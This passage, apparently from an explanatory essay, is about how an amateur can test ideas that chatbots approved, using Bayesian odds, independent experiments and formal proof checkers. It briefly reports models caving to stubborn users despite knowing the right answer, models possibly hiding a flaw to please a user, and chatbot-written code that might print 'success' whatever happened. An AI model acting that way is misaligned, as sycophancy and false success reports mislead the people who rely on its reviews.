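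Suppose Nadia's rule predicts that the next market town on a medieval road will be six to eight miles from the last. If the rule is right, 90% of towns fit, and if it is wrong, 25% fit by chance. Each town that fits multiplies the odds that the rule is right by 3.6, and each that doesn't divides them by 7.5. She writes down the prediction, chooses ten new towns without looking at the distances, and finds that eight fit. The odds rise about 500-fold, which raises the probability that the rule is right from 1% to 84%.

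This assumes that each town is separate evidence, which may not be true of neighbouring towns on the same road. But no town's position depends on what a chatbot wrote about it. Ten approvals from models with the same blind spot could not have changed her belief as much.

An experiment's result can still depend on who designed it. If A chose the ten towns, it might have chosen ones known to fit. A prediction can also be correct but useless. One reader gave the example of a theory that a classroom contains 20 people. Another pointed out that plenty of good science involves no new experiment, and that an amateur can often start by comparing an idea with existing data. Nadia, for example, might find a published list of medieval markets to check before she drives to any towns.

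A claim about software can similarly be checked by running code outside the chat. Brooks relied on ChatGPT's reports, but he could have had a friend encrypt a sentence, keep the key and ask him to recover the text. The friend would need to hold the answer because a program written by the same chatbot might print "success" whatever happened. One developer who commented on eggsyntax's post tells AI research agents to assume that any surprising result comes from a bug and to keep looking until they find it.

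For pure mathematics, eggsyntax offers no test beyond the second opinion, so a formal proof checker is useful there. The proof's author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, regardless of how elegant the prose is or how many chatbots admired it.

The checker can't test whether the formal theorem matches what the author meant. One reader recalled believing they had solved P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. They had turned a hard problem into an easy one and solved that, but it was still just as hard to turn that solution into an answer to the original. A checker might have approved each step of the easy part. Before he could use a checker, Brooks would have had to define what it means for a number to "emerge" over time.

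### If the model can find the mistake itself

Much of this caution dates from 2025, when one reader of eggsyntax's post doubted that language models could produce or verify new ideas at all. Eggsyntax disagreed at the time, and the doubt is now out of date, because models solve open problems in mathematics and find errors in experts' work. A person who consults one may therefore get a better review than any friend could give.

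If a stronger model endorses 90% of right theories but only 3% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds by 30. This raises the probability that Nadia's theory is right from 1% to 23%, compared with 2.9% after the weaker chatbot's approval. Approval from a second model of the same quality would raise it to 90% if the two models' errors were independent. But accurate models tend to share more of their remaining mistakes, and if the second model endorses every wrong theory that the first endorses, its approval adds nothing. Better models therefore make the first opinion more valuable, but not necessarily the second.

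A stronger model also won't necessarily answer candidly. The models that gave in to the stubborn user often still had the right answer in their reasoning, so a stronger model could find the flaw in Nadia's rule and not mention it, to please her. She would still need the fresh conversation and the neutral question.

More importantly, Nadia can now ask a capable model for something she can check. If B produces a counterexample, she can test it without trusting B. If B proves a theorem and a proof checker accepts it, it no longer matters that A and B share training, provided the formal statement is the right one. Her rule isn't a theorem, but B might find an old survey with the locations of forty more markets. Once she has confirmed that the survey exists, she can measure the distances herself.
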